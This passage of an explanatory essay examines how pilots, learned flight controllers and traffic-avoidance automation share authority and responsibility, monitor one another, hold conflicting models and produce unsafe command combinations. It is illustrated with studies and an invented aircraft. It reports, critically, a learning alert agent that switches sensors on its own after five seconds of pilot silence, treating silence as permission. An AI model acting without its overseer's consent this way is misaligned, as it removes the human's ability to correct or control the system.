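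The researchers state that the sample does not represent all systems. Neogi and colleagues add that the MIT team found most of the entries while reading about teaming, a literature that probably favours designs with elaborate teamwork. Designers can also easily propose dynamic authority in a concept paper, whereas an aircraft in service has passed certification, and its designers may have dropped the feature in the process. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that designers want machines to work in these ways, but weak evidence about how much of this will ever be used in flight.

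### Authority can move, but who answers for the result?

P can give R authority over altitude by pressing a button, but responsibility for the flight is much harder to pass on. eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the official online text of section 91.3 of the US aviation rules, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. It contains no exception for flights on which a machine does the flying. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may break other rules in the same part of the code as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the decision in writing if the regulator asks.

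At the AIAA AVIATION Forum in 2026, Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, argued from the rule that a person can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it later, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome (Aerospace America, 2026). The rule applies equally to remote and onboard pilots. In Pritchett's view, today's designs let the machine act freely and require a person to supervise it, spot a subtle problem in time and take over at once, often in a situation the person has rarely practised. Pritchett blames the design, because most autonomous systems cannot detect when they are reaching their limits and alert the supervisor, who therefore has to wait for something to go wrong.

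*Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper written for the standards organisation ASTM by Blanks, Cook and colleagues, distinguishes responsibility from accountability. It defines responsibility as the duty to carry an assigned task through to its conclusion, and accountability as the obligation to answer for it. On these definitions a machine can hold both authority and responsibility, and only accountability has to stay with a person or an organisation. Much of the apparent disagreement with Pritchett is therefore about terminology. Pritchett means legal responsibility for the outcome, which the white paper would call accountability, and both conclude that a machine cannot hold it.

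But Pritchett's argument does not settle a substantive question in the white paper, which is who should answer for the automation's decisions. Blanks and colleagues lean towards the operator, the company that runs the flights, because it buys, configures and maintains the automation and writes the procedures for using it. They compare this with maintenance, where an airline remains answerable for an engine overhaul even when an outside workshop does the work. The comparison has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. A company can meaningfully answer for a machine's decisions only if it can oversee the machine, adjust it and see how it reaches those decisions. Seeing how decisions are reached would be especially hard with learned controllers such as R and A. The manufacturer understands them better than the airline does, and even the manufacturer may be unable to explain a particular command.

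The emergency clause is also a problem, because under the present rules only the pilot in command, not the company, may decide to break a rule in flight. Suppose A avoids another aircraft by descending below the legal minimum height over a town. The descent may be the right choice, but A is not the pilot in command, and P may have had no time to decide. Blanks and colleagues ask whether a pilot could make such a decision in advance by configuring the machine, or whether the regulator could approve the manoeuvre beforehand as part of the company's procedures. They leave both questions open.

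They suggest separating control authority from command authority. Control authority covers the handling of the aircraft, which automation may eventually take over completely. Command authority covers the decisions that belong to the pilot in command, especially when to depart from the rules. The white paper cites the European regulator's position that "a human is always in command". P could then give A all the control authority during an encounter and keep command. The distinction is clear enough on a long flight with time to think, but it is less clear what P would command in the half minute before a possible collision.

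### Why a mismatch creates work

An authority–responsibility mismatch occurs when one controller is authorized to act but another is responsible for the result. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) traces the idea to work by David Woods in 1985 and describes the tasks a mismatch creates for the responsible controller. If controller P is responsible for controller R's choice of altitude, P has to find out what R did, judge whether the result is acceptable, and perhaps intervene. P needs information for these tasks that R has and P may lack. A list of duties that reads "R chooses the altitude" includes none of these tasks.

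How much monitoring the pilot must do, and of what kind, depends on exactly what the machine takes over. Neogi and colleagues give the example of electric aircraft that take off vertically and cruise on wings. Studies have found these aircraft difficult to control as they slow down and shift from wing lift to rotor lift, and engineers have proposed an automatic hover mode. The mode could engage by itself below a certain ground speed, command the rate of deceleration, or bring the aircraft to a stop at a chosen point. Some of these versions could leave the pilot less aware of what the aircraft is doing and so require frequent checks of the displays.

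Ijtsma and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the work created by mismatches between authority and responsibility. Three aircraft approached Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport under one air traffic controller. The researchers ran all 25 combinations of five ways to divide authority and five ways to divide responsibility between the crews and the ground. Whenever one agent carried out a task that another was responsible for, the software generated a monitoring action for the responsible agent.

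In the simulation, giving the crews more authority reduced the controller's own tasks but added monitoring where the controller stayed responsible. The total demand on an agent depended more on how responsibility was divided than on how authority was divided. Timing also mattered, because in one run the controller's monitoring came in three bursts, the last at the end of a busy period of other work. For ordinary tasks, agents most often needed information that another agent had set when air and ground split the work evenly, because each side's actions then depended on the other's.

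Part of this result follows from the model's design. The responsible agent checked every mismatched task instantly and perfectly, and the check was an empty placeholder. An agent responsible for every task must therefore either do or watch each one, however authority is divided. The model cannot show whether watching R choose an altitude is easier or more tiring than choosing one. It does show that a plan can overload a person who never makes a mistake, a problem that more training would not solve.

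### Five delivery drones and a failing battery

Pritchett's group at Penn State later used the same simulation software to study how well monitoring works when it isn't assumed to be perfect. Neogi and colleagues report that the group modelled a cookie delivery service using small drones, which remote operators fly beyond their line of sight. In a simulated day, 5 electric drones flew 30 missions, for a total of 60 flights. One drone had a degraded battery. If nobody detected the problem, the drone would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight.

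During the simulation, the software generated monitoring actions where authority and responsibility did not match. The researchers compared basic, full and extended monitoring, and varied which team members had what information and when they made their checks. For each variation, they measured how often monitoring detected the bad battery and how often it raised a false alarm. No form of monitoring was perfect, and accuracy varied a good deal with both of these factors.

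Timing matters because a check is useful only after the fault has become visible and before the vehicle departs. When an agent's workload rose, its monitoring was delayed until after departure, so it had in effect missed the check. Distribution also matters, because the agent responsible for a vehicle may not have the data that would reveal the fault. In the invented aircraft, R receives the battery state, but P, who is responsible for the flight, sees only a summary.

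Accuracy also depended on whether the monitor compared the vehicle with an operational objective, such as having enough energy for the next flight, or with an idealised model of the process. Suppose a battery has lost a fifth of its capacity. It would still meet the operational objective if the next flight were short, and the fault would stay hidden until a longer one. A comparison with a model of a healthy battery would reveal the fault at once, but it might also fail an older battery that was still good enough for the day's work. A stricter comparison would probably catch more faults but also raise more false alarms.

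Neogi and colleagues report that monitoring increased the agents' workload and the amount of information they had to exchange, but they give no figures. A high workload in turn delays monitoring, so beyond some point, extra checks could cause an agent to miss more important ones.

Pilots also have a reason to skip checks, because being late with a task has immediate consequences, while a missed check usually goes unnoticed if all is well. Airlines counter this with crew resource management, a set of practices for cockpit teamwork that makes monitoring an explicit duty. Neogi and colleagues think new operations might need an equivalent. A single pilot such as P has no colleague to notice a missed check, and neither R nor A is assigned to check on P.

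The simulated agents could handle only a limited number of tasks, but they did not get bored. They still missed the battery fault in some runs because of where the information was and when they looked. Accident reports tend not to separate this explanation from boredom. The simulation covered only delivery drones with one kind of fault, so it cannot provide a miss rate for a pilot in a passenger aircraft.

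### Are people poor monitors?

According to Aerospace America, Pritchett told the forum that "human operators are poor monitors" and cited a 1951 report by the US National Research Council. Neogi and colleagues interpret what appears to be the same document, known as the Fitts report after its lead author, as claiming only that people are poor *passive* monitors. That leaves open how well people monitor when they have an active part in the work. Pritchett's explanation, that it is hard to "just sit and stare at this thing", also describes passive watching, so the two sides may disagree less about people than their summaries suggest.

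The difference still matters for design. If fixed limits of human attention cause the misses, better displays and training won't achieve much, and the machine has to raise the alarm itself. If badly designed tasks and tools cause them, engineers can change those. Neogi and colleagues want designers to distinguish these causes. They also warn against giving machines every task they do well, since this can leave the human without the situational awareness needed to step in.

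The Turkish accident fits neither version of the claim very well, because the three pilots missed the falling speed while busy with other tasks. In the Penn State simulation, too much work also led to a missed check. The narrower reading of the Fitts report seems closer to this evidence. P still has reason to worry under that reading, because a pilot with two reliable machines will spend long periods watching passively and may then become extremely busy without warning.

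Pilots also catch many problems. Pritchett pointed out that roughly 20% of normal commercial flights have a technical malfunction, which pilots usually handle as a routine part of the job. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 review of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases the pilots had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. This is good evidence that pilots can handle problems nobody foresaw, but it doesn't show how often they fail to, because the review covered incidents that ended well. It is also easier for pilots to notice a fault in an aircraft they are flying than to notice that a machine is flying it badly.

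Pritchett's remedy is to judge a machine partly by its teamwork. It should announce what it is doing and why, ask for help as it reaches its limits, adapt to changing goals, and explain its strategy in terms that a busy pilot can grasp quickly. Human pilots do this when one tells the other in advance that he or she will slow down if they meet turbulence. A could likewise tell P that it will climb if the approaching aircraft has not turned within ten seconds, which would give P a specific prediction to check. Pritchett would also give machines some of the dull work, such as routine radio calls and wide system checks, and let pilots do more of the flying.

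An automated system that needs a pilot's help must request it at the right time. A team led by Collins Aerospace tried to train a software agent to learn when a pilot wants a warning about position errors during landing. Neogi and colleagues report that the agent's preferences settled after about 35 trials, and that false alarms fell when it could learn different tolerances for different phases of flight. But the team used scripted answers in place of a pilot's, and the final settings were sensitive to the initial values and could vary with the rule for ending the training. Two aircraft with the same software could therefore warn their pilots at different thresholds, and a pilot who flew both would have to learn what the absence of a warning meant in each.

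The problem grows when one person is responsible for several aircraft. The display then has to stimulate the person enough to keep their responses from slowing, without overwhelming them. US regulators already allow some such operations with small drones, but they approve each one as an exception to the ordinary rules.

A pilot who notices a problem must also be able to intervene. Neogi and colleagues write that this requires awareness of the situation, enough time and the necessary skill, which can fade with disuse. On some new aircraft, even all three may not be enough. If the software that controls the individual rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails catastrophically, they write, it is unclear what a pilot could do to recover. Section 91.3 would still make P the final authority and responsible for the outcome, even if P had no effective way to intervene.

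## What happens when the controllers and the pilot hold different models?

A pilot can intervene in time only if the pilot's model of what the machines are doing is roughly right. The machines act on their own models, which can differ because of a faulty sensor, as when the Turkish flight's autopilot and autothrottle used altimeters that disagreed. Models can also diverge when every sensor works, because the controllers receive different information or have learned to interpret it differently.

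### What each controller has to model

A controller needs a model of the process it controls, of the environment, and of the other controllers. For A, the traffic-avoidance controller on the invented aircraft, the process is the aircraft, including how quickly it responds to a climb command. The environment includes the air and the nearby traffic. The other controllers are P and R, whose commands can add to A's or undo them. Kopeikin and colleagues list a controller's collaborators separately from "other controllers" in their general diagram of a team. Under that distinction, P and R would be A's collaborators, and the crew of an approaching aircraft would be among the "other controllers".

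Three controllers have six models of one another, because P's model of A is separate from A's model of P, and either can be wrong alone. In the encounter at 3,000 feet they might look like this:

| Whose model | Of whom | What it should include | How it might be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's | R | When R gives up height to save charge | P thinks R never descends near traffic |
| P's | A | How close traffic must come before A acts | P expects A to act earlier than it does |
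| R's | P | Whether P is holding the stick | R's policy treats P's input as a gust |
| R's | A | Whether A has begun to avoid traffic | R has no model of A at all |
| A's | P | Whether P is already turning away | A's prediction has P flying straight on |
| A's | R | The height R will choose next | A's prediction has the aircraft staying level |

Each of n controllers has to model the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) models in total. Adding air traffic control to the three controllers on board raises the number from 6 to 12. When two such aircraft meet, their six controllers need 30 models.

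One controller's model of another can include the other's own models. For example, P may rely on A having the information that R has started to descend. Each of the n(n − 1) models can include n − 1 of these second-order models, so there are n(n − 1)² of them, or 12 for three controllers and 150 for six. Most never matter, but one may have mattered at Überlingen, where the Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio and could easily have assumed that the Zurich controller then knew about it.

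A learned controller may have no separate part that models the others. R's policy converts inputs into commands, and its assumptions about P and A come only from training. If R trained in a simulator where only the wind and R's own commands changed the aircraft's height, its policy will probably respond to A's climb as if wind had caused it.

People's models are incomplete too. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the psychology, describes them as simplifications that keep enough detail to act on. It repeats the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's clear key many more times than necessary. The habit works every time, so nothing prompts them to correct the belief behind it. A pilot could likewise fly for years with a wrong model of R before a flight on which the error mattered.

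A team has a shared mental model when its members have similar models of the task and of each other's roles in it. The review reports that human teams with such a model perform better, because members can predict what the others will need and do. But similar models can still be inaccurate. If P, R and A all used the same faulty altimeter, they would agree on the height and all be wrong.

### An aborted landing

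Bowers and Thomas, in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, show how two sensible models can produce a dangerous result. Their example is an uncrewed aircraft such as the X-47B, which can land itself on an aircraft carrier while a remote operator supervises. They constructed the example to teach the method, not to describe an accident.

The analysts start from an unsafe control action, in which the software aborts the landing when fuel is too low, and ask why it would do so. The aircraft has no direct measurement of the crosswind at the landing site because its designers considered one redundant. Instead, the software measures sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from one side, while the aircraft is still high up, and uses it to estimate the crosswind below. Its rule is to abort immediately if the crosswind is too strong, so it aborts when the sideslip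 is high.

The remote operator has different information. The operator knows that fuel is low and has a report from the ground that the crosswind is acceptable. The aircraft has also confirmed that it will land, but this confirmation did not take crosswind into account, and the software doesn't send the operator its crosswind estimate. The operator therefore expects a landing and sees no reason to use the one command that would force the aircraft to land.

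The software aborts the landing without warning. The operator naturally responds by requesting another landing, but the software still has the same rule and may well get the same reading, in which case it aborts again. Each attempt uses fuel, and there may be little left by the time the operator works out that only the override will help.

The software and the operator each had information the other lacked. The ground report would have corrected the software's estimate, and seeing that estimate would have led the operator to expect an abort. Bowers and Thomas list several causes, and removing any one might break the chain of events. The software could wait for a measurement at a lower altitude before deciding, or warn the operator before it aborts. The operator's procedure could cover what to do after an unexpected abort. Bowers and Thomas also criticise a "bad permanence assumption" in how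 the software ranks crosswind against low fuel. This probably means the software treats a strong crosswind as lasting, although wind can ease within a minute while the fuel only runs down.

The example has one machine and one person, so it has only two models of another controller. A second machine would make the misleading confirmation easier to produce. On the invented aircraft, suppose R tells P that the landing will go ahead because the battery cannot support another attempt. A then aborts the landing because another aircraft has strayed towards the runway. R's message was correct given R's data, but it covered only the part of the decision that R controls, while it looked to P like a statement about the whole aircraft.

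### What learning adds

In the aborted landing, an engineer could find the software's faulty assumption by reading its rules. Training can give R and A assumptions that nobody wrote down, and these can differ even if both machines have the same sensors. Developers might reward R for the charge left on arrival and A for distance from traffic, so the two policies would respond to different features of the same encounter. They might also have trained R on flights along a quiet coast and A on flights near a busy airport. In a situation that only one training set covers, the other machine's commands are little better than guesses, and P would have no easy way to tell which machine's commands are well founded. Neogi and colleagues warn that a learned component may stop meeting its specification outside its training conditions, including when a new user has different preferences.

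Developers could train R and A together, but partners who train together can form conventions, which are arbitrary choices that work only because both sides make them, like driving on the left. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll and colleagues (2019) studied this using a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver soup. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored well together but much worse with people. An agent trained with a model that imitated human play did better with real humans.

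*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates the reason with a game that has ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each choose a lever, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. If two agents from separate training runs are paired, and each has settled on one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine, averaging 0.11 points. They would have scored 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, but an agent that trains with only one partner has no reason to prefer it.

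The agents in these studies were far less capable than today's, but the lever argument does not depend on capability, since both agents play perfectly with the partners they trained with. On the invented aircraft, R and A might happen to learn a convention in which A dips the nose slightly before a climb and R then holds back its own commands. This would work well until the airline replaced A with another company's controller that did not dip the nose. R would then keep commanding descents during avoidance manoeuvres. P, who took no part in the training, would have seen the dips as a harmless movement and wouldn't connect their disappearance with the conflict.

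Software updates can also make a pilot's model out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measured how far a new version of a system preserves what its users have learned about the old one. Their compatibility score is:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version got right)

Suppose A's old version handles 900 of 1,000 test encounters correctly. P has learned to recognise the other 100, which mostly involve gliders, and takes over every time, so none of the 1,000 goes wrong. The new version handles 950 correctly, but 40 of its 50 errors are in encounters that the old version got right. It still handles 860 of the original 900 correctly, so its compatibility is 860 ÷ 900, or about 96%. P continues to watch for gliders, where only 10 errors remain, and has no reason to watch the other 40 encounters. A now makes half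 as many errors as before, but P fails to catch 40 of them, up from 0.

Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate update could make a human-AI team perform worse. They proposed penalising new errors more heavily during training, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In a related study from the same year, they found that people work better with a system whose errors follow a simple and consistent pattern. This research has moved slowly, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still finds that few studies have compared different patterns of error.

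These studies involved one person with one machine. An update to A would affect R as well as P, because R's policy may depend on how the old A behaved. In a team of n controllers, changing one can invalidate the models that the other n − 1 hold of it. An airline can brief P about the new version before the next flight, but R would need retraining or at least new tests.

### A machine that learns when to warn

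A machine may also learn about its pilot. In a NASA project called AHMIIAS (Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems), a team led by Collins Aerospace trained an agent to learn when a pilot wants warnings about position errors. The agent runs on Soar, a software architecture that chooses among written rules. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), an earlier paper from the project, notes that engineers can verify such rules because they are statements in formal logic. Learning adds a number to each rule, which helps the agent choose when two rules both apply, such as one for alerting the pilot and one for staying silent.

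In the team's experiment, a script standing in for the pilot raised or lowered these numbers in response to the agent's choices. The researchers tried several learning policies but had no principled way of knowing when to stop training. They ran 50 trials, and the numbers settled after about 35, with the rule for alerting near 1.70 and the rule for staying silent near −1.60. Neogi and colleagues call the ending of training "more an art than a science" because the final threshold could depend on the starting values and the stopping rule.

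Stable numbers show that the agent has stopped changing, but not that it has learned the right threshold. The numbers also stabilize easily when a script gives the same answer every time. A real pilot might welcome a warning on a calm morning and dismiss the same one during a difficult approach.

Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, extended the agent to three position sensors: satellite navigation, a laser scanner and an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's motion. They divided the possible errors into four ranges. The agent always stays silent in the normal range, always alerts in the most serious one, and learns the pilot's preference only in the two between, which limits the harm if it learns a preference wrongly. A display shows the pilot what the agent has learned, with levels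 that will trigger an alert in red and the others in green. P could therefore check this part of the machine's model of P directly, which is not possible for most of the six models in the earlier table.

The paper reports that the agent successfully learned the pilot's preferences, but its details don't fully support this. One table lists different preferences for each sensor, while the description of the experiment says the scripted pilot wants a warning at the second of the two middle levels or above. The pilot doesn't want warnings about small errors in the inertial unit under either account. Yet the agent's score for giving those warnings was 0.95, close to the reward of 1 for a correct choice. The experiment is stronger evidence that such an agent can reach a stable preference than that this preference matches the pilot's.

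The script also rewarded or penalised every decision the agent made, including decisions to stay silent. A real pilot can accept or reject an alert, but usually can't respond to one that never came. If P is busy and dismisses two useful alerts, the agent may stop giving them, and it would then get no responses that could correct the mistake.

Ganeriwala and colleagues examined what happens when the pilot doesn't respond. They built a formal model of the agent and the pilot and used software to search it for violations of the safety requirements. Two requirements failed when the pilot was silent. The first required the pilot to respond. The second allowed an unreliable sensor to stay in use only if it had just become unreliable, the pilot had disagreed with the alert, or no reliable replacement had been available a step earlier. The software found a two-step counterexample in which the agent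 recommended a reliable sensor, the pilot didn't answer, and the unreliable sensor stayed in use. In the implemented version, the agent can switch sensors itself after five seconds without a reply, provided the error is within a safety threshold. This avoids the deadlock by treating silence as permission, but a silent pilot may be busy, may not have noticed the alert, or may be working out why it is wrong.

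Neither experiment trained two agents together. But two agents that learned separately from the same pilot could easily learn different thresholds. R might warn of position errors above 30 metres and A only of those above 60. If the error were 45 metres, R would warn and A would stay silent. P might take A's silence as independent evidence that the position is fine, when both agents have the same measurement and differ only in their training.

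The agents could also affect each other's training through the pilot. If R's threshold is slightly lower, its warning always comes first. P accepts R's warning and dismisses A's a moment later because it adds nothing. This trains R to keep warning and A to stop. P now has one source of warnings instead of two, and may not realise it until P switches R off.

### When two AI teammates disagree

Telling P how R and A work seems an obvious remedy. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) reports an experiment that tested something close to it. Eighty US adults, recruited online, managed an imaginary disaster-relief team with two AI agents. On each of 12 tasks, participants placed food supplies and a generator on a map of a storm-damaged city. One agent suggested where to put the food and the other where to put the generator. Each agent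 also combined data about flooding and no-go areas into a summary map, and participants saw only these summaries.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 20. For two groups, the agents processed the data in the same way, so their summary maps always matched, but on 6 of the 12 tasks both maps were wrong. For the other two groups, the agents processed the data differently, and on 6 tasks only one map was wrong, alternating between the agents. One group in each pair also received a "team model", an explanation of the agents' tendency to make errors and of any inconsistency between them.

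Narayanan and Feigh report test statistics but no standard effect sizes. Their largest statistic, 50.25, is too big to come from 40 people, since the test they used cannot exceed 39 for that number. They therefore seem to have compared individual decisions, of which 40 people made 480. On that assumption, dividing each statistic by 479 gives the share of the variation that the explanation accounts for:

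| Effect of the explanation on | When the agents' maps matched | When the agents' maps conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the placements | No clear effect (under 0.1%) | Worse (1.9%) |
| How often participants opened the maps | Less often (6.5%) | Less often (1.7%) |
| Time per decision | Shorter (10.5%) | Shorter (6.7%) |

These effects are small to moderate. They are less certain than the reported p-values indicate, because 12 decisions by one person are not independent.

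The explanation saved participants time. When the maps conflicted, those who had it also reported less mental demand, and it accounted for about 14% of the variation in those ratings. They also judged the two agents more fairly. Participants without it thought the food agent caused trouble more often, although the agents were equally accurate.

But the explanation did not improve participants' decisions, and it made them slightly worse when the agents conflicted. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that it initially created an "illusion of understanding", while participants without it noticed the conflicting maps and checked more carefully. They add that participants with the explanation improved by about 1.0 percentage point per task over the 12 tasks, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.6 for those without it. The difference between those rates is too small to count as evidence that the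 explanation sped up improvement. If the paper's margins of 0.4 are standard errors, the difference is smaller than its own standard error of nearly 0.6. A longer experiment might confirm that the explanation eventually helps.

People with the explanation also accepted the agents' suggestions more often. Narayanan and Feigh see this as a benefit because participants were no worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but they were no better at it either. If people accept more suggestions while their share of correct judgements stays the same, the additional suggestions must include about as many wrong ones as right ones. The agents were right only half the time, so accepting more of their suggestions was not much of a gain.

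The most useful result for a pilot may be that disagreement between machines can reveal an error. Participants with conflicting maps could see that at least one was wrong, and the correct one was always available. Those with matching maps got no such warning when both were wrong. If engineers gave R and A a shared estimate of the wind, they would contradict each other less often, but P would lose a sign that the estimate was bad. That sign is useful only if P has time to act on it. The participants faced no danger and could study their maps, whereas P may have half a minute. The time an explanation saves could matter more in a cockpit than it did in the study, but the checks people skip because of the explanation could matter more too.

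P might learn more from discussing a flight afterwards than from an explanation beforehand. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes adapting the debriefings that human teams hold after a mission, so that people and their AI agents review events and the decisions behind them. A replay could show P when R's descent and A's climb began to conflict, and what data each machine had at the time.

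Even an accurate account of a machine's abilities may not determine how people work with it. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams in which a human expert secretly controlled a supposed AI member. The all-human teams performed better, and the gap grew as the task became harder. The reported statistics imply that team type accounted for about 54% of the variation in performance, a very large effect, though from only 22 observations. Poor machine skill can't explain the result. People may have behaved differently because they thought their teammate was a machine, but the expert may also have acted differently while posing as an AI.

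Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, offer a theory of how such beliefs affect disagreements. People who think of an AI system as a tool treat a disagreement as a technical matter and look for the error in the data or the method. People who think of it as a teammate may see the same disagreement as a lack of support or a failure to do its part. Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary because few studies have observed conflicts of the second kind. They also cite older research on automation in which operators commonly responded to a conflict by ignoring the machine and relying on their own judgement. After a few confusing disagreements, P could start ignoring both R and A, and would then lose the benefit of A's traffic data.

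These models are hard to measure directly in both people and machines. Researchers can question a person, but *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that the questions can change the answer by drawing attention to something the person had not considered. For example, asking P in mid-flight whether R is about to descend gives P a reason to check. A machine's model can be even harder to measure. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, describes simulations that compared all-human teams with teams containing one or two artificial agents. The mixed teams needed clear communication about goals, but the researchers could not assess the agents' mental models, so they could say little about how well the agents' understanding matched the humans'.

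## How are unsafe combinations of commands found?

Analysts can easily list the commands R is able to give, even if they cannot find out what its learned policy assumes about A. STPA-Teaming, the extension of STPA in Kopeikin's thesis, starts from such commands. Analysts list the combinations that the controllers could give together and work out when each combination would be dangerous, before asking what might lead the controllers to produce it. The list is the same whether a controller follows written rules or a learned policy.

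### Commands that are safe one at a time

Suppose the invented aircraft is flying level at 3,000 feet towards rising ground. It must reach at least 3,400 feet within a minute to clear the ground safely. Another aircraft will cross overhead at 4,600 feet, and the two must stay 1,000 feet apart, so the first aircraft must not go above 3,600 feet. Each climb or descent command is for a change of 500 feet over that minute, and in this example the flight control system adds up the commands it receives. One climb command takes the aircraft to 3,500 feet, which is safe. With no command it stays too low, and with two climb commands it reaches 4,000 feet, only 600 feet below the other aircraft.

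The hazard comes from the whole set of commands, so a verdict on one controller's command means little until the analyst has specified the other two. For example, a climb by P is safe if R and A do nothing. P can also safely do nothing if R climbs. Even a descent by P would leave the aircraft at 3,500 feet if R and A both commanded a climb. Whatever any one controller does, the other two could make the result safe or dangerous.

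Plain STPA can catch some interactions between controllers. In an example that Kopeikin and colleagues take from a 2021 study by Johnson, Kopeikin and Leveson, a fleet controller proposes courses of action for uncrewed aircraft and a human operator approves them. The unsafe control action is approving a proposal too late, when it no longer serves the mission. This could happen because the fleet controller revises its proposals so often that the operator is always reviewing a new one.

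That analysis started from a late command. When P and R both command a climb to clear the ground, neither command is late or obviously wrong, so the analyst has less reason to look further.

Car engineers faced a similar difficulty a decade before Kopeikin's thesis. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (Placke, 2014) presents a way to analyse several control systems together within STPA, including systems that might have been developed separately. Suppose one system holds a car's brakes at a traffic light, while another starts the car moving when the vehicle ahead pulls away. Each could pass its own tests, yet the car might strain against its brakes or lurch when the brakes release. Kopeikin's method extends this kind of analysis to teams that include people, and to controllers that hand authority to one another or change roles during a flight.

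### Listing what the controllers could do together

For every controller and every action, there are two possibilities: the controller gives the action or withholds it. If n controllers can each give m actions, there are n × m of these choices, so the total is:

combinations = 2^(n × m)

Kopeikin and colleagues use two controllers with two actions each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. P, R and A can each command a climb or a descent, which gives 2⁶ = 64. If all three could also command left and right turns, there would be 2¹² = 4,096.

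None of these totals includes the circumstances of the flight. In Kopeikin and colleagues' table, each combination has a space for the context that would make it hazardous. When all three controllers do nothing, for example, the aircraft is perfectly safe in level flight over the sea but in danger in front of a hill. These are six of the 64 combinations for the aircraft with ground ahead and traffic above:

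| P | R | A | Height after one minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | 3,000 feet | Gap: too close to the ground |
| Nothing | Climb | Nothing | 3,500 feet | Safe |
| Climb | Climb | Nothing | 4,000 feet | Overlap: too close to the traffic |
| Nothing | Climb | Descend | 3,000 feet | Opposed commands: too close to the ground |
| Climb | Climb | Descend | 3,500 feet | Safe, because A cancels the extra climb |
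| Nothing | Nothing | Descend | 2,500 feet | A harmful command and a gap: too close to the ground |

A commands the descent in the fourth row because it has data about the traffic but none about the ground, and it may predict from the aircraft's rate of climb that the aircraft will continue past 3,600 feet.

The analyst writes each dangerous row as an unsafe combination of control actions, or UCCA. The statement covers what every controller gives and withholds, then the context, then the hazard. The gap and the overlap become:

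- P does not provide climb or descend, R does not provide climb or descend, and A does not provide climb or descend, when the aircraft must gain at least 400 feet within a minute to clear the ground. [Hazard: too close to terrain]
- P provides climb and does not provide descend, R provides climb and does not provide descend, and A does not provide climb or descend, when another aircraft is crossing 1,600 feet above. [Hazard: less than minimum separation]

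The wording is laborious, but it makes the analyst account for controllers that do nothing. In the first statement, no controller gives a command, so an analyst who looked only for bad commands would miss that case.

The fifth row shows why it helps to list combinations that turn out to be safe. P and R both command a climb when only one is needed, and A's descent happens to cancel the excess. If P decides that A is malfunctioning and switches it off, P removes a command that was wrong for the terrain but creates a new danger. The combination becomes the overlap in the third row, and the aircraft climbs to 4,000 feet.

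Of the 64 combinations, 15 end at 3,500 feet and the other 49 are hazardous. That ratio is not an estimate of risk, because the controllers' commands aren't random. P and R might both climb on most flights towards high ground, while some other combinations might never occur.

### Commands in the wrong order

STPA has four types of unsafe control action. The first two concern whether an action is given or withheld, and the other two concern its timing and duration. Kopeikin and colleagues extend the timing and duration types to teams by comparing the start or end of one controller's action with the start or end of another's. Their table for two controllers and two actions has eight rows.

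The eight possibilities are easiest to follow in a handover. Suppose R has been climbing to clear the hill and P takes over the climb. There are four pairs of events to compare, and either event in a pair can come first:

| Events compared | If R's event is first | If P's event is first |
|---|---|---|
| R starts, P starts | R climbs before P joins in | P climbs before R joins in |
| R starts, P ends | R has started by the time P stops | P has stopped before R starts |
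| R ends, P starts | R stops before P takes over | P starts before R stops |
| R ends, P ends | P holds the climb longer | R holds the climb longer |

Any actual sequence satisfies four of the eight statements, one from each line of the table. Only six complete sequences are possible, because neither controller can stop a climb before starting it. Each statement isolates one relation in time that could cause trouble. The analyst can then write, for example, "R ends climb before P starts climb when the ground ahead is rising."

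The third line matters most for a handover. Unless R stops exactly when P starts, there is either a gap when neither commands the climb or an overlap when both do. No design can reliably avoid both the gap and the overlap, so engineers have to decide which is less dangerous and limit how long it lasts.

In this example, the analyst can calculate the limit. A single climb command ends at 3,500 feet, which leaves a margin of 100 feet in either direction. At 500 feet per minute, the aircraft gains 100 feet in 12 seconds. During a handover, the climb can therefore have no controller, or two, for up to 12 seconds without exceeding the margin. The analyst has to add this duration from knowledge of the aircraft. The ordering alone doesn't give it, because "before" could mean half a second or half a minute.

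The order in which commands arrive can also determine which one a person follows, as it seems to have done for the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen. A list of who gave which command would not show that order, so only the timing statements would capture it.

Timing adds 96 statements to the 64 combinations. P, R and A form three pairs of controllers. Within each pair, one controller's climb or descent can coincide with the other's climb or descent, which makes four pairings of actions, or 12 in all. Each pairing has eight orderings, which gives the 96 statements.

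### Keeping the list manageable

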